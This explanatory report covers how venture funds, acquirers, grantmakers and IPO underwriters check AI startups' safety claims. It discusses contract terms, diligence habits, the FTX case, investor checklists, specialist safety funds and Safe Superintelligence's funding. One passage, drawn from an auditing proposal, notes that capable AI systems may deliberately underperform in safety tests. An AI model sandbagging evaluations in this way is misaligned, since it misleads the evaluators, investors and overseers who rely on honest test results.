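# How investors and acquirers verify the safety claims of AI startups

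## Safety claims, deals and due diligence

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems raise money partly on safety claims, which are statements that a company's AI system, product or conduct meets some standard of safety. A company might claim that its product rarely makes mistakes, or that it will hold back a model that proves dangerous. Venture funds act on such claims when they buy shares in young companies, as do larger firms that acquire those companies, foundations that give grants, and members of the public who buy shares once a company lists on a stock exchange. Due diligence means the checks they make before committing money. Technical due diligence is the part that tests whether the technology does what the company says.

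The term "due diligence" grew out of American securities law. The Securities Act of 1933 makes underwriters, the banks that sell a new issue of shares, liable for false statements in the offering documents unless they reasonably believed the documents after a "reasonable investigation". The words "due diligence" do not appear in the Act, as FindLaw's *Underwriter Due Diligence In Securities Offerings* points out; lawyers derived them from that defence. In private deals, the investor largely decides how much to investigate.

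Most of this work is confidential, so outsiders know about the usual procedure mainly from template contracts and law firms' advice to clients. These sources show what a careful investor can ask for, but not how often investors ask for it. An investor may have checked a startup's safety claims even if there is no public record of it.

### Four kinds of safety claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. How well safety claims meet this definition varies widely with their subject.

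Some safety claims state a measured property of a product, such as "our system makes an unsupported statement in fewer than one summary in a thousand." To check this claim, an outsider needs either the definition of an unsupported statement, the test cases, the raw outputs and the scoring rule, or enough access to run a new test. The company holds nearly all of this. Its customers hold some of the rest, because they see the product's mistakes in daily use.

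A claim about the effect of a method is harder to verify. "Our training technique makes models less deceptive" is a causal claim, so testing it requires comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the technique, using a valid measure of deception. Other researchers can repeat the experiment if the company has published the method in enough detail; otherwise, only the company has the evidence.

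Some safety claims are promises about conduct, such as "we will pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold." An investor can't confirm at signing that the company will keep such a promise, but can check whether the threshold is specific, who decides that a model has crossed it, whether the company may rewrite the promise, and how the company behaved when an earlier promise became expensive to keep. The company holds the internal test results and records of release decisions that would prove a breach. Brundage and colleagues observed that outsiders are often ill-equipped to judge whether a developer's actions match its stated principles.

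Factual claims about governance, such as "an independent trust elects a majority of our directors," are the easiest to check. The evidence is in a few legal documents, chiefly the company's charter, the trust agreement and any contracts among shareholders. American companies file their charters with a state office. The other documents usually stay private, but an investor's lawyers can request and interpret them. A claim that the trustees would use their power against the company's commercial interest is harder to check, because it is closer to a promise.

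Many public safety statements, such as "Our model is aligned", give an investor nothing to check until the company names a test, a method or a commitment. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend.

### A venture round

In a venture round, a company sells new shares to several funds at once. The lead investor offers a term sheet, a short outline of price and conditions, and the other funds expect it to do most of the checking. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, only the confidentiality and exclusivity provisions of a term sheet bind the parties. Lawyers then draft the full contracts. Gunderson Dettmer, another law firm, explains that they often do this while legal due diligence is still going on, because waiting would delay the deal.

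Technical questions tend to come around the time of the term sheet. The company opens a data room, an online folder of contracts, accounts, policies and technical papers, and its staff answer questions and demonstrate the product. *Dear Advisor* (2023), a guide for founders by a consultant who does this work for venture funds, describes a live demonstration from start to finish, questions about data leakage and wrong predictions, and sometimes a review of the data room. The consultant may ask how the product responds to typical customer behaviour, to see what "errors out or silently fails". According to the guide, the goal is to judge whether the AI brings customers value and helps the company grow, not to evaluate the AI as such. Other funds may dig deeper than this one consultant does, but an examination of this kind could easily miss a safety claim that has no bearing on sales.

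The contract provides further protection through representations and warranties, which are statements of fact for which the company is liable if they prove false. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American trade body, publishes a model share purchase agreement. According to the notes to the version from NVCA (2024), these statements exist mainly to force disclosure. The company must list every exception in a disclosure schedule, and preparing and reviewing that list drives the due diligence on both sides. Nixon Peabody adds that the schedules matter because in a fast-moving venture deal "extensive diligence may not occur".

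The model contract covers AI only narrowly. In an optional clause in the 2024 text, the company confirms that it uses generative AI tools lawfully, keeps confidential material out of them and has not endangered its ownership of its inventions by using them. The clause does not cover the safety of a model that the company itself sells. In another optional clause, drug companies vouch that the descriptions, protocols and results of their studies and trials, as given to investors, are accurate and complete in all material respects. An investor could ask an AI company for the same assurance about its safety tests, but would have to draft the clause specially. British practice may be moving faster. Northridge Law's *Early-stage investments* reports that the British venture capital association's model subscription agreement now includes "comprehensive company warranties" on AI and its uses.

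The NVCA text also has a general disclosure clause, in which the company confirms that it has supplied all the information the purchasers requested and that its statements in the contract and closing certificates are not materially false. Those statements do not include safety claims made only in a pitch or a blog post, and an investor who never requested the test results cannot complain under the clause that the company didn't supply them.

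If an investor learns before closing that a safety claim is false, it can refuse to close, because the representations must be true on the closing date. After closing, the investor has fewer options. A fraud suit under federal securities rules generally requires proof that the seller knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A suit for breach of contract may not require that proof, but according to the NVCA's notes, venture investors do not expect to sue companies or founders over good-faith statements that later prove wrong. Such a suit would also take money from a company that the investor partly owns.

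Investors can keep some leverage by paying in instalments, known as tranches, as the company reaches agreed milestones. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) advises both sides to tie milestones to "objective, auditable criteria", and passing a safety test fixed in advance could be one such milestone. A separate contract can give investors a continuing right to information and bind the company to other obligations after closing. The standard model for this contract is NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025).

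Under the NVCA model documents, each smaller investor in a round declares that it is relying only on the company and its officers, and agrees that the other investors are not liable to it for their part in the deal. A fund that trusts the lead investor's reputation instead of doing its own checks (proxy due diligence) therefore has no legal claim on the lead if the lead's checks were poor.

### An acquisition

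An acquirer usually checks safety claims more thoroughly than a minority investor does. In *Digital Diligence*, a guide for deal lawyers, Tobey, Fulton and Darling (2025) write that a minority investor may review a few concerns and rely on the contract, while the acquirer of an AI company needs an exhaustive review before the deal. They recommend that the buyer request model cards (short technical descriptions of a model and its limits), risk assessments, testing and validation results, audit results and summaries of training data, and then interview the engineers, who often know of limitations and incidents that the documents leave out. For technology that could cause harm, the buyer should also ask whether anyone has examined the worst ways it could fail. Missing documents count as a finding, because without a record of testing the buyer has no sign that anyone has verified the system's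 safety.

Reading a seller's test results is a different check from testing the system. Much of what MoFo's *M&A Annual Review 2025* lists as common in AI diligence is paperwork, such as governance policies, inventories of tools, risk assessments and bias audits. The law firm Skadden goes further, urging buyers to ask how models perform in rare or extreme situations and under red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make them fail. It says buyers often need specialist outside firms for this work. One of its reasons is that models can underperform "outside of carefully controlled demos".

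Buyers also have stronger remedies than venture investors, because the sellers receive cash that the buyer can claim back under the contract. Skadden suggests representations that the seller's disclosures about model safety are accurate, with longer claim periods and higher compensation caps than ordinary representations carry. An indemnity obliges the seller to cover specified losses. To secure it, a neutral third party can hold part of the price in escrow for a set time, and the buyer can recover from that money if a problem comes to light. Under an earnout, the buyer pays part of the price only if the business or its technology later meets agreed targets.

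Some buyers insure themselves against false representations instead. This insurance may be starting to cover less for AI. JD Supra's *M&AI* reports that insurers have begun to do their own AI diligence and that exclusions are starting to appear. All these remedies have a time limit, a cap or both, so the buyer alone may bear the loss from a rare failure that first appears years after the sale.

### A grant

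A grantmaker funds work for a stated purpose and receives no shares. Procedures vary between foundations, but typically the applicant submits a proposal and a budget, a programme officer questions the applicant and perhaps consults outside researchers, and the two sides sign an agreement that sets out what the money is for and which reports are due. Access to unpublished results or to the systems themselves depends on what the grantmaker requests and the applicant accepts. Because the work usually has not been done yet, the officer mostly judges the people and their plans.

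If a claim proves false, the grantmaker can withhold later payments, decline to renew the grant and, where the agreement allows, demand the return of misspent funds. Honest research that fails to make anything safer is not normally a breach of the agreement.

### A public offering

When a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a disclosure document, the prospectus, as part of a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Before the sale, the underwriters and their lawyers interview managers and read internal documents, partly to preserve the legal defence that gave due diligence its name. The SEC's staff read the filing but do not run the company's models. They send comments where they think the filing breaks disclosure rules or omits something material to investors. According to Mayer Brown (2021), the first letter may contain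 from a few comments to 70 or more, and several rounds usually follow.

In an IPO, ordinary buyers can read the prospectus and other public information, but they can't use a data room or question the company's engineers. The SEC releases its correspondence with the company some weeks after its review ends, which is too late for anyone who buys on the first day. But these buyers have stronger legal rights than most private investors, because the company and its underwriters can be liable for material misstatements in the prospectus.

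### Why safety is harder to check than revenue

Investors and acquirers can check a startup's revenue against records held outside the company, such as customers' invoices and bank records of payments, and accountants follow common rules about what counts as a sale. In the NVCA model contract, a company can therefore confirm in a sentence or two that its accounts follow those rules. No comparable sentence exists for safety, because the parties would first have to agree on what to measure and how.

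Even when investors have a way to measure safety, serious failures may be so rare that detecting them takes a large sample. A hundred demonstrations without a failure provide almost no evidence about an error that occurs once in ten thousand uses. A product on sale may handle more cases in a day than an investor's adviser could examine in the weeks that due diligence lasts.

The company also decides who sees what. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, describes a dilemma: a developer's own statements draw on inside knowledge but carry a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may be free of that conflict but often lack access. Testing the public product is not enough, because a developer may run its most dangerous systems only internally or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. It may also have good reason to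 keep some details secret, since they could help an attacker. Unlike outside researchers, investors can make access a condition of funding, though a company with several eager funders can decline.

A company can mislead investors by running twenty safety tests and reporting only the best five, even if each reported result is accurate. It can also choose its definition of failure after seeing the results, or test one version of a model and sell another. An investor can guard against this by specifying the test, the version and the pass mark beforehand, and by asking for every result, including those from abandoned tests. Internal safety staff can't fully replace these checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. It also warns that more capable systems may deliberately underperform in tests, in which case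 even an honest company could report a misleading score.

Some safety claims concern systems that do not exist yet. A company that promises to build a safe and very powerful model offers its investors a plan and a team, with nothing to test. Under the NVCA contract, the company confirms that it prepared its business plan in good faith, but expressly does not warrant that it will achieve the results. Finished systems can be tested, but Tobey and colleagues point out that their accuracy can drift without any change to the code, so a sound test result from the week of the deal may no longer hold a year later.

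*Frontier AI Auditing* predicts adverse selection when investors cannot tell good safety claims from bad ones. In adverse selection, poor goods drive out better ones because buyers cannot see the difference. Careful developers pay for testing and safeguards, while less careful ones can make much the same claims for less money.

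## What venture funds check before they invest

The most detailed evidence on how venture funds investigate companies is about ten years old. For *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (2019), Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. These firms managed 63% of American venture money and included 38 of the 50 most active investors. The respondents described their own habits, and successful funds were probably more likely to answer, so the results may make the industry look better than it is.

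### Time, references and the team

For each deal it closed, the average firm considered about 100 companies, met the managers of 28, discussed ten among its partners and did formal due diligence on about five. A deal took 83 days to close, and the firm spent 118 hours on diligence and called ten references. Firms specialising in information technology, the group closest to today's AI investors, spent only 76 hours and closed in 59 days. The 76 hours cover all diligence, including reference calls and market analysis. A firm that gave a quarter of them to the technology would spend 19 hours on it, less than three working days for one person.

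Venture investors tend to give more weight to the management team than to the product. When asked for the most important factor in choosing a company, 47% of firms named the team and 13% the product. Among technology specialists, the figures were 50% and 12%. Healthcare specialists, who spent 120 hours on diligence, were the exception: 34% put the product first and 32% the team. Gompers and colleagues suggest that intellectual property and other assets matter more, relative to people, in health businesses. Another reason may be that regulators require drug and device companies to run trials, which give investors evidence about the product. Few AI companies have to produce similar evidence before they raise money.

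About 44% of firms said they often make investment decisions on gut feeling. A fund that does this will tend to judge a safety claim by the people who make it. This is a reasonable way to screen out dishonest or careless founders, but it is much less useful when capable, honest researchers are wrong about whether their method works.

First-hand accounts of diligence also focus on talking to references and customers. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025), a law review article on venture funds, cites a 2023 panel at Brown University where speakers described calling references "off sheet", meaning people the founders had not named. Speakers also discussed asking customers why they bought a product and whether they planned to expand its use. For a safety claim, the most useful person to call might be an engineer who ran the tests and has since left the company.

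This kind of checking does seem to give investors useful information. Aran and Packin also describe a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of the internal memoranda behind 42 venture investments. The funds had drawn on consultants, customer interviews, industry contacts and other companies they owned, and their early views of a company's managers, competition and strategy were related to how the investment later performed. But this is evidence of commercial judgement, and a fund with good commercial judgement can still be unable to spot a badly designed safety test.

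### Competition and proxy due diligence

Aran and Packin argue that even this level of checking breaks down when money is plentiful. Around 6% of venture investments typically produce 60% or more of the returns, so a fund can survive many failures, but missing one of the rare winners can ruin its results. When many funds want the same deal, the founders can choose among them, and funds compete on speed and on being pleasant to work with as well as on price. Talking about a founder's vision helps the relationship, but awkward questions about accounts or governance can harm it. A fund known for being slow may not hear about the next deal.

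Each fund has a reason to let others do the checking. Careful checks would benefit everyone who deals with the company, but the fund that makes them bears the whole cost and may lose the deal. Aran and Packin call this a collective action problem. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, warned in 2016 that newer investors were using the reputation of a company's existing backers "as a proxy for due diligence".

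During the boom of the early 2020s, the hedge fund Tiger Global became known for completing its diligence in days. Everett Randle of the investment firm Founders Fund wrote in 2021 of a process that sometimes took one day, with a single meeting and a profit and loss statement. Research by the legal scholar Jennifer Fan indicates that investors cut back on reference calls and increasingly skipped background checks. She also found that only about half of venture deals required a formal legal opinion, down from about three-quarters three years earlier. Aran and Packin cite these accounts and conclude that the habits Gompers and colleagues recorded look out of date for the 2020s, though they expect funds to check more carefully in a downturn.

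If they are right about the cause, checks are now most likely to weaken in AI deals. CFA Institute's *AI in Venture Capital* (2025) describes AI startups as dominating both venture funding and valuations.

Much of the evidence for hurried diligence comes from journalists and from investors talking about their rivals. Fu and Taylor (2024), whom Aran and Packin cite, gathered more systematic evidence by using mobile phone signals to estimate how intensively funds investigated companies. Funds did less diligence when the market was hot and when the company was far away, and less diligence was associated with more volatile investment performance. A fund that depends on a few huge winners may accept the extra volatility, which is one reason skipping checks can be rational.

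### What investors missed at FTX

The main case in Aran and Packin's article is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that raised over $2 billion from well-known investors and collapsed in November 2022. FTX was not an AI company, but its investors relied on it to keep customers' money safe. The venture firm Sequoia Capital invested $214 million after what it called a "rigorous diligence process". Sequoia failed to uncover the problematic ties between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

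Aran and Packin infer from accounts written after FTX's collapse that time pressure in 2021 probably pushed Sequoia's team to rely on reputation and on other investors. Tiger Global fits this explanation less well, because it hired Bain & Company for diligence before investing $38 million and still missed the problem. According to the same accounts, investors examined FTX's technology and market but neglected fraud and governance. The case is therefore better evidence that investors asked the wrong questions than that they copied one another.

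The warning signs at FTX included poor bookkeeping, weak controls over customers' money, inexperienced financial officers and complaints from former staff. An investor could have found at least some of these with document requests and phone calls, without special knowledge of cryptocurrency. Testing a claim about an AI model takes more skill, and a fund with no machine learning staff has to hire outside experts. Outsourced diligence may be less effective. In a 2017 study of private equity, Cumming and Zambelli found that companies performed better when a fund's own staff had done the diligence than when the fund had outsourced it.

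Aran and Packin distinguish fraud risk from innovation risk, the ordinary chance that a new idea fails, which venture investors expect and tolerate. A false safety claim can be fraud, as when a company invents an error rate, or it can be an honest mistake about whether a training method reduces deception. An investor who treats every doubtful safety claim as innovation risk has little reason to ask for the test results, and so may never learn whether the claim was fraudulent.

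A fund's own backers put little pressure on it to check carefully. These backers, called limited partners, are mostly wealthy families and institutions such as pension funds and endowments. Delaware law, which governs most of these partnerships, lets the fund's managers limit their duties by contract, and a typical clause excuses mistakes made in good faith. Limited partners rarely sue. They also spread their money over many companies, so they may gain from a fund that moves fast and checks little. Losses from poor checks can fall on a startup's employees and customers, who often take a famous investor's name as a sign that someone has examined the company closely.

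After FTX collapsed, the SEC asked the exchange's investors whether they had diligence procedures and had followed them. In 2023, plaintiffs in a class action accused Sequoia and two other firms of lending the exchange credibility. Even so, Aran and Packin oppose strict mandatory rules because these could remove useful flexibility and send founders to other sources of capital. They recommend non-binding SEC guidance for each sector, a voluntary industry code, software that speeds up routine checks, and enforcement only for gross negligence and fraud. Guidance written for AI could at least list the test results a fund should request.

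### An illustrative calculation

In an example with invented numbers, a fund thinks there is a 20% chance that a startup's safety claim is false. If the claim is false, investing would cost the fund $4 million. A test would catch 70% of false claims, so testing would save the fund 0.20 × 0.70 × $4 million, or $560,000, on average.

The test costs $80,000. It also delays a deal worth $3 million in expected profit, which another fund may take in the meantime. If the delay creates a 15% risk of losing the deal, the expected loss is $450,000. Testing then costs $530,000 in total, slightly less than the test is worth. At a 20% risk, the total rises to $680,000, and the fund does better to invest without testing. The fund breaks even at a 16% risk.

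Most of the cost comes from the delay. Halving the price of the test would save the fund $40,000, while cutting the risk of losing the deal from 15% to 5% would save $300,000. A startup that had already completed a credible test would remove nearly all of the obstacle.

We can use the same numbers to see why proxy due diligence is tempting. If the fund believes that the lead investor has already run this test and that the startup passed, it will put the chance that the claim is false at about 7% instead of 20%. A second, independent test of the same quality would then save only about $195,000 on average, and it would not be worth running if the risk of losing the deal were above 4%, so the fund has good reason to skip it. But if the lead never ran a test, the chance is still 20%, and every fund in the round has invested without anyone having tested the claim.

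The fund also counts only its own losses. If a false claim would cost customers another $6 million, then even at a 20% risk that the claim is false, testing would save the fund and its customers a combined $1.4 million on average, far more than the test costs. The fund would still decline to test, because its own share of the saving is $560,000, which is less than the cost of the test.

The example leaves out false alarms. If the test also wrongly failed 5% of true claims and the fund walked away each time, the fund would lose roughly another $120,000 on average. The test would then cost more than it saved, even at a 15% risk. A noisy safety test can therefore be worse for an investor than no test, which gives funds a good reason to distrust immature evaluations.

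### Checklists and pledges

Some investors have published what they intend to check. Twenty-one funds, including several that specialise in cybersecurity or defence, have signed Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*. Its 14 voluntary commitments apply only to new deals that the signatory leads. The signatories say the commitments mainly reflect the issues they will examine in due diligence.

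Four of the 14 commitments directly concern AI safety. The funds pledge to ensure that their companies look for risks "such as potentially dangerous emergent capabilities", test software before and after installation, test AI models robustly and guard against misuse, and adopt good practice such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. The wording gives companies a lot of discretion. For example, they are expected to carry out red-teaming only "as appropriate", and each company may choose its own methods. A company could satisfy the pledge by telling the fund that it tests its models. None of the commitments requires the fund to read the results or repeat a test.

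*AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), a checklist from UT Ventures at the University of Tennessee, begins with three questions for a 15-minute call. One is whether the company can give a live, unscripted demonstration using inputs the investor supplies on the spot. The others concern gross margin and the three largest customers' daily use of the product. The full list covers subjects from benchmark scores to staff turnover.

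| What the fund looks for | Paladin Capital Group | UT Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Model test results | The company must test robustly | Exact scores, set against off-the-shelf models on the same tests |
| Resistance to attack | Red-teaming or similar tests, as appropriate | Whether the company has tested systematically for hijacking through crafted inputs |
| Errors in real use | The company must identify and reduce risks after release | Current error rate, how the company measures it, and what happened when customers met errors |
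| Evidence from outsiders | No requirement | Who reviewed the system's design and what they concluded; who tried to break into it, and when |
| Evidence the fund sees itself | No requirement | Unscripted demonstration and server logs |
| Limits on AI agents | No specific requirement | Which actions need human approval, and how fast the company can reverse a mistake |

The Tennessee list is most useful for catching companies that exaggerate how much their AI does. It cites Builder.ai and Nate, two startups accused of passing off human labour as automation. Server logs or a demonstration with fresh inputs could expose this. A demonstration is a much weaker test of reliability, because a small sample misses rare errors. Thirty unscripted inputs would probably expose a failure rate of 5%, but not one of 0.1%.

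UT Ventures also lists warning signs, such as benchmark results that appear only in sales pitches and agents whose actions nobody can undo. Another is a claim to have "solved" hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false or unsupported statements. UT Ventures treats this claim as a sign of dishonesty or misunderstanding. The only warning sign with a numerical threshold is a gross margin below 50% at scale. Without a threshold for errors or successful attacks, two investors could hear the same answers and reach opposite conclusions.

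Both documents have gaps on the most ambitious safety claims. The Tennessee list has no question about whether a training method makes a model more honest, or whether a company would keep a promise to stop development. Paladin's pledge mentions dangerous capabilities but lets each fund decide what counts as evidence of them. Neither document reports how often investors have used it or turned down a company because of it.

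In December 2025, Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) announced a third tool, a set of diligence questions that funds can adapt to a company's sector and stage. The institute, which campaigns for people's control over their data, developed the questions with two investor networks. The questions are meant to uncover hidden technical and governance problems, dependence on a single model supplier, and choices about data that could damage users' trust. These are reasonable concerns for an investor, but they are more about who controls a company's data and models than about whether a particular safety claim is true.

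*Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) collected answers from 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 73% believed that companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, and more than 90% saw major investment opportunities in infrastructure for responsible AI. The respondents were probably more sympathetic than the average fund, because the organisers distributed the survey through networks devoted to responsible and impact investing. Investors can also believe that safety is profitable without checking for it. Those who see safety as a selling point may welcome a good safety claim and have little wish to disprove it.

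Some of the pressure to do more comes from limited partners. Project Liberty Institute's *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* cites an earlier study in which 88% of limited partners were interested in evidence-based diligence questions about data and AI to ask venture funds. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports that about half of venture investors surveyed expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised money. In the United States, limited partners have begun asking funds how they manage AI risk.

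Such questions could change a fund's incentives, since it might lose a backer over a poor answer. But not all advice to limited partners includes them. The framework in CFA Institute's article, written for people choosing among AI venture funds, covers whether the funds' companies could survive a new product release from OpenAI and how crowded their markets are. It treats customers' trust as a barrier to competitors but does not cover whether the fund has tested any technical claim.

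### Specialist safety funds

A few venture funds invest in AI safety as a business. In principle, they should be able to test startups' safety claims more cheaply and quickly than other investors can, because their partners and advisers already know the field.

Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that launched its first fund in 2024, backs young companies in AI assurance, the tools and services that help show whether AI systems are safe and reliable. *Juniper Ventures*, a page by the AI safety research training programme MATS, gives the backgrounds of three of the firm's partners. Nick Fitz and Griff Bohm have founded companies. Esben Kran founded Apart Research, a safety research organisation, and built DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in language models. Someone who has built such a test is well placed to find weak points in a startup's own evaluation. Juniper describes the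 sectors it invests in, but there appears to be no public account of how it tests a company's claims before investing.

Lionheart Ventures, also in San Francisco, invests in AI and mental health. According to a copy of its home page in Longterm Wiki's *Lionheart Ventures Official Website*, the fund looks for "exceptional, ethical founders" and has a network of expert advisers. F4 Fund's profile, *Lionheart Ventures*, lists the AI safety specialists Roman Yampolskiy, Jeffrey Ladish and Richard Mallah among those advisers. It isn't publicly clear whether they examine individual deals, see unpublished test results or can block an investment. Like the investors surveyed by Gompers and colleagues, Lionheart emphasizes the team, but it looks for good character as well as ability.

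The size of a specialist fund also limits what it can check. F4 Fund reports that Lionheart typically invests around $1.5 million, had raised $10 million for its second fund by May 2026, and usually joins rounds that others lead. An $80,000 test like the one above would equal about 5% of such an investment. A small investor that follows a lead also has little power to demand access to a company's models. So Lionheart may have to rely on the lead investor's checks even when its own advisers know more about AI safety than the lead.

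The close ties that give these funds their expertise also create conflicts of interest. Juniper's partners mentor researchers through MATS, help shape their projects, and hope that some will start or join assurance companies. If one of those researchers later asked Juniper for money, the partners would be judging work they had helped design. Kran also founded Seldon Labs, an accelerator for AI safety startups, so Juniper could face the same conflict with companies that come through it.

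A fund also has a conflict of interest if one of its companies assesses another, because it would profit from a favourable result. Juniper has backed Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and AIUC, which certifies and insures AI systems. DNV, a Norwegian assurance company that committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund, says the fund has also invested in Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Lionheart has a similar problem because it owns shares in both the AI developer Anthropic and Gray Swan, which sells red-teaming of language models. There is no public evidence that either fund has influenced an assessment, but an outsider should not count either fund's investment in one of these companies as an independent check on it.

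Some AI developers also fund safety research. The UK AI Security Institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the supporters of its Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million, alongside Halcyon Futures, which backs new AI safety organisations. An investor looking for an expert with no financial tie to a leading developer may therefore have few to choose from.

Neither Juniper nor Lionheart appears to publish the deals it has rejected or its reasons. Most venture funds keep such decisions private, partly to stay on good terms with founders, so outsiders see only the companies that received investment. They cannot tell whether a specialist fund rejects many startups over weak safety evidence or almost none, and so cannot judge how strongly its backing supports a company's claims.

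## Safe Superintelligence and Goodfire: investing with and without published research

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Goodfire have both raised large sums for work on alignment. SSI had published no research by August 2026, while Goodfire publishes methods that an investor could try to reproduce. Goodfire works on interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

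### SSI's funding

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They planned to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that can do everything people can do and doesn't threaten them, and to sell nothing until it was built.

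SSI announced its first funding round in September 2024. It raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The company had about ten employees, according to *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) from IT之家, another Chinese outlet, so the round valued SSI at roughly $500 million per employee.

The 2025 round is less well documented, because SSI did not announce it. Inshorts' *Google, NVIDIA invest in OpenAI co-founder Ilya's SSI* reports that SSI raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. IT之家 dates the round to April and 智东西 to March. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* relies on one unnamed person for the news that Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia had also invested.

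On July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial investment" in SSI and access to NVIDIA's newest chips, which would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. The companies did not disclose the amount, but Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) cites a Reuters report that put it at $5 billion.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Named investors | What an outsider could inspect |
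|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global, SV Angel | Founders' careers and earlier papers; a short mission statement |
| March or April 2025 | $2 billion (reported) | $32 billion (reported) | Greenoaks (lead); Alphabet and Nvidia (reported) | The same |
| July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | Not disclosed | Nvidia | The same, plus Sutskever's interviews and one founder's departure |

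智东西, citing the data firm PitchBook, reports that SSI raised $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, but the two earlier rounds total only $3 billion. Either SSI raised another $4 billion without naming the investors, or PitchBook's figure already included some or all of Nvidia's money.

### What SSI's investors had to go on

The founders' records were the main evidence. Sutskever contributed to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current wave of AI, and later to OpenAI's GPT models. Nearly all of this work made AI more capable. His record on safety is shorter. He helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and co-wrote its paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The team trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI that surpasses them. The strong model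 outperformed the weaker one but usually fell short of what it achieved with correct labels. An investor could read this paper as a sign that Sutskever took the problem seriously and had a way to study it, but it did not show that he had solved it.

The team's record also became less relevant to anyone who had invested because of its three founders after one of them left. Gross, then chief executive, moved to Meta's new superintelligence lab in mid-2025, and Sutskever took over.

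SSI's own publications added almost nothing. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from a Chinese AI news outlet, describes two years without public research, during which the company's website held little more than a mission statement and a link for job applicants. The closest thing to a product description came from a handful of interviews with Sutskever. In the longest, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he argued that adding data and computing power would no longer bring the leaps of the past decade, and that current models generalise far worse than people do. When the Nvidia deal came, he said SSI's research was about "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", as quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. He gave no method or test result in either statement.

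In August 2026 rumours spread that SSI was about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor, said on a podcast that the release would come that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to an unnamed model that would be the year's most important release. If he meant SSI's model, both previews came from people whose funds owned shares in SSI. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also relays estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

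According to the same rumours, the model could update its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while reading a document. Current models generally keep their weights fixed after training. Globes reports that experts expected such a model to be safer, but that it was far from certain SSI had built a safer one. Safety tests of a model that keeps learning would go out of date especially quickly.

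### Nvidia's look inside

Nvidia is the only investor known to have described its access to SSI. It said it entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research", and that SSI had spent two years on a new direction towards "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". Nvidia also employs many people who could judge a training method.

But the announcement leaves open whether Nvidia's staff ran any experiments, read internal papers or watched a presentation. It contains no test results, and it presents robust alignment as the aim of the research, not something SSI has achieved. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia credited SSI with significant research milestones, but Nvidia's release contains no such statement. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive,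 praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs, starting with AlexNet, and looked forward to new ones.

Nvidia also had commercial reasons to invest. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and The Decoder points out that the deal helps Nvidia hold off Google as a rival supplier. Globes expects SSI to return the money by buying Nvidia's processors. If SSI spent the whole $5 billion that way, Nvidia would get the sum back as revenue, and its stake in SSI would have cost it only what it spent making the hardware. On those terms, a chipmaker could sensibly invest in a lab whose research it thought merely promising. Alphabet was in a similar position in 2025 because Google was supplying SSI with chips under a large contract.

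### The case for betting on people

When a company has nothing to test, an investor can still act rationally by judging its founders. Past research success is some evidence of future success, and few people had a record like Sutskever's. An investor who waited for a working system would pay far more for the shares, if any were still for sale. SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold within about seven months of its first round, though the company had no product or paper.

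Investing in SSI can also make sense at very low odds of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SSI will be worth $1 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that later share sales will halve each early investor's stake. An investor who buys at a valuation of $5 billion breaks even on average if the chance of success is 1%. At $32 billion, the chance must be 6.4%. Someone who knows the field could believe either figure after a few conversations with Sutskever, without seeing an experiment.

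This calculation accounts for safety only if the investor includes it. "Success" means that SSI becomes extremely valuable, which might happen because its AI is safe or only because it is powerful. SSI's share price is therefore a poor guide to whether its investors believe the safety claim, and an even poorer guide to whether the claim is true.

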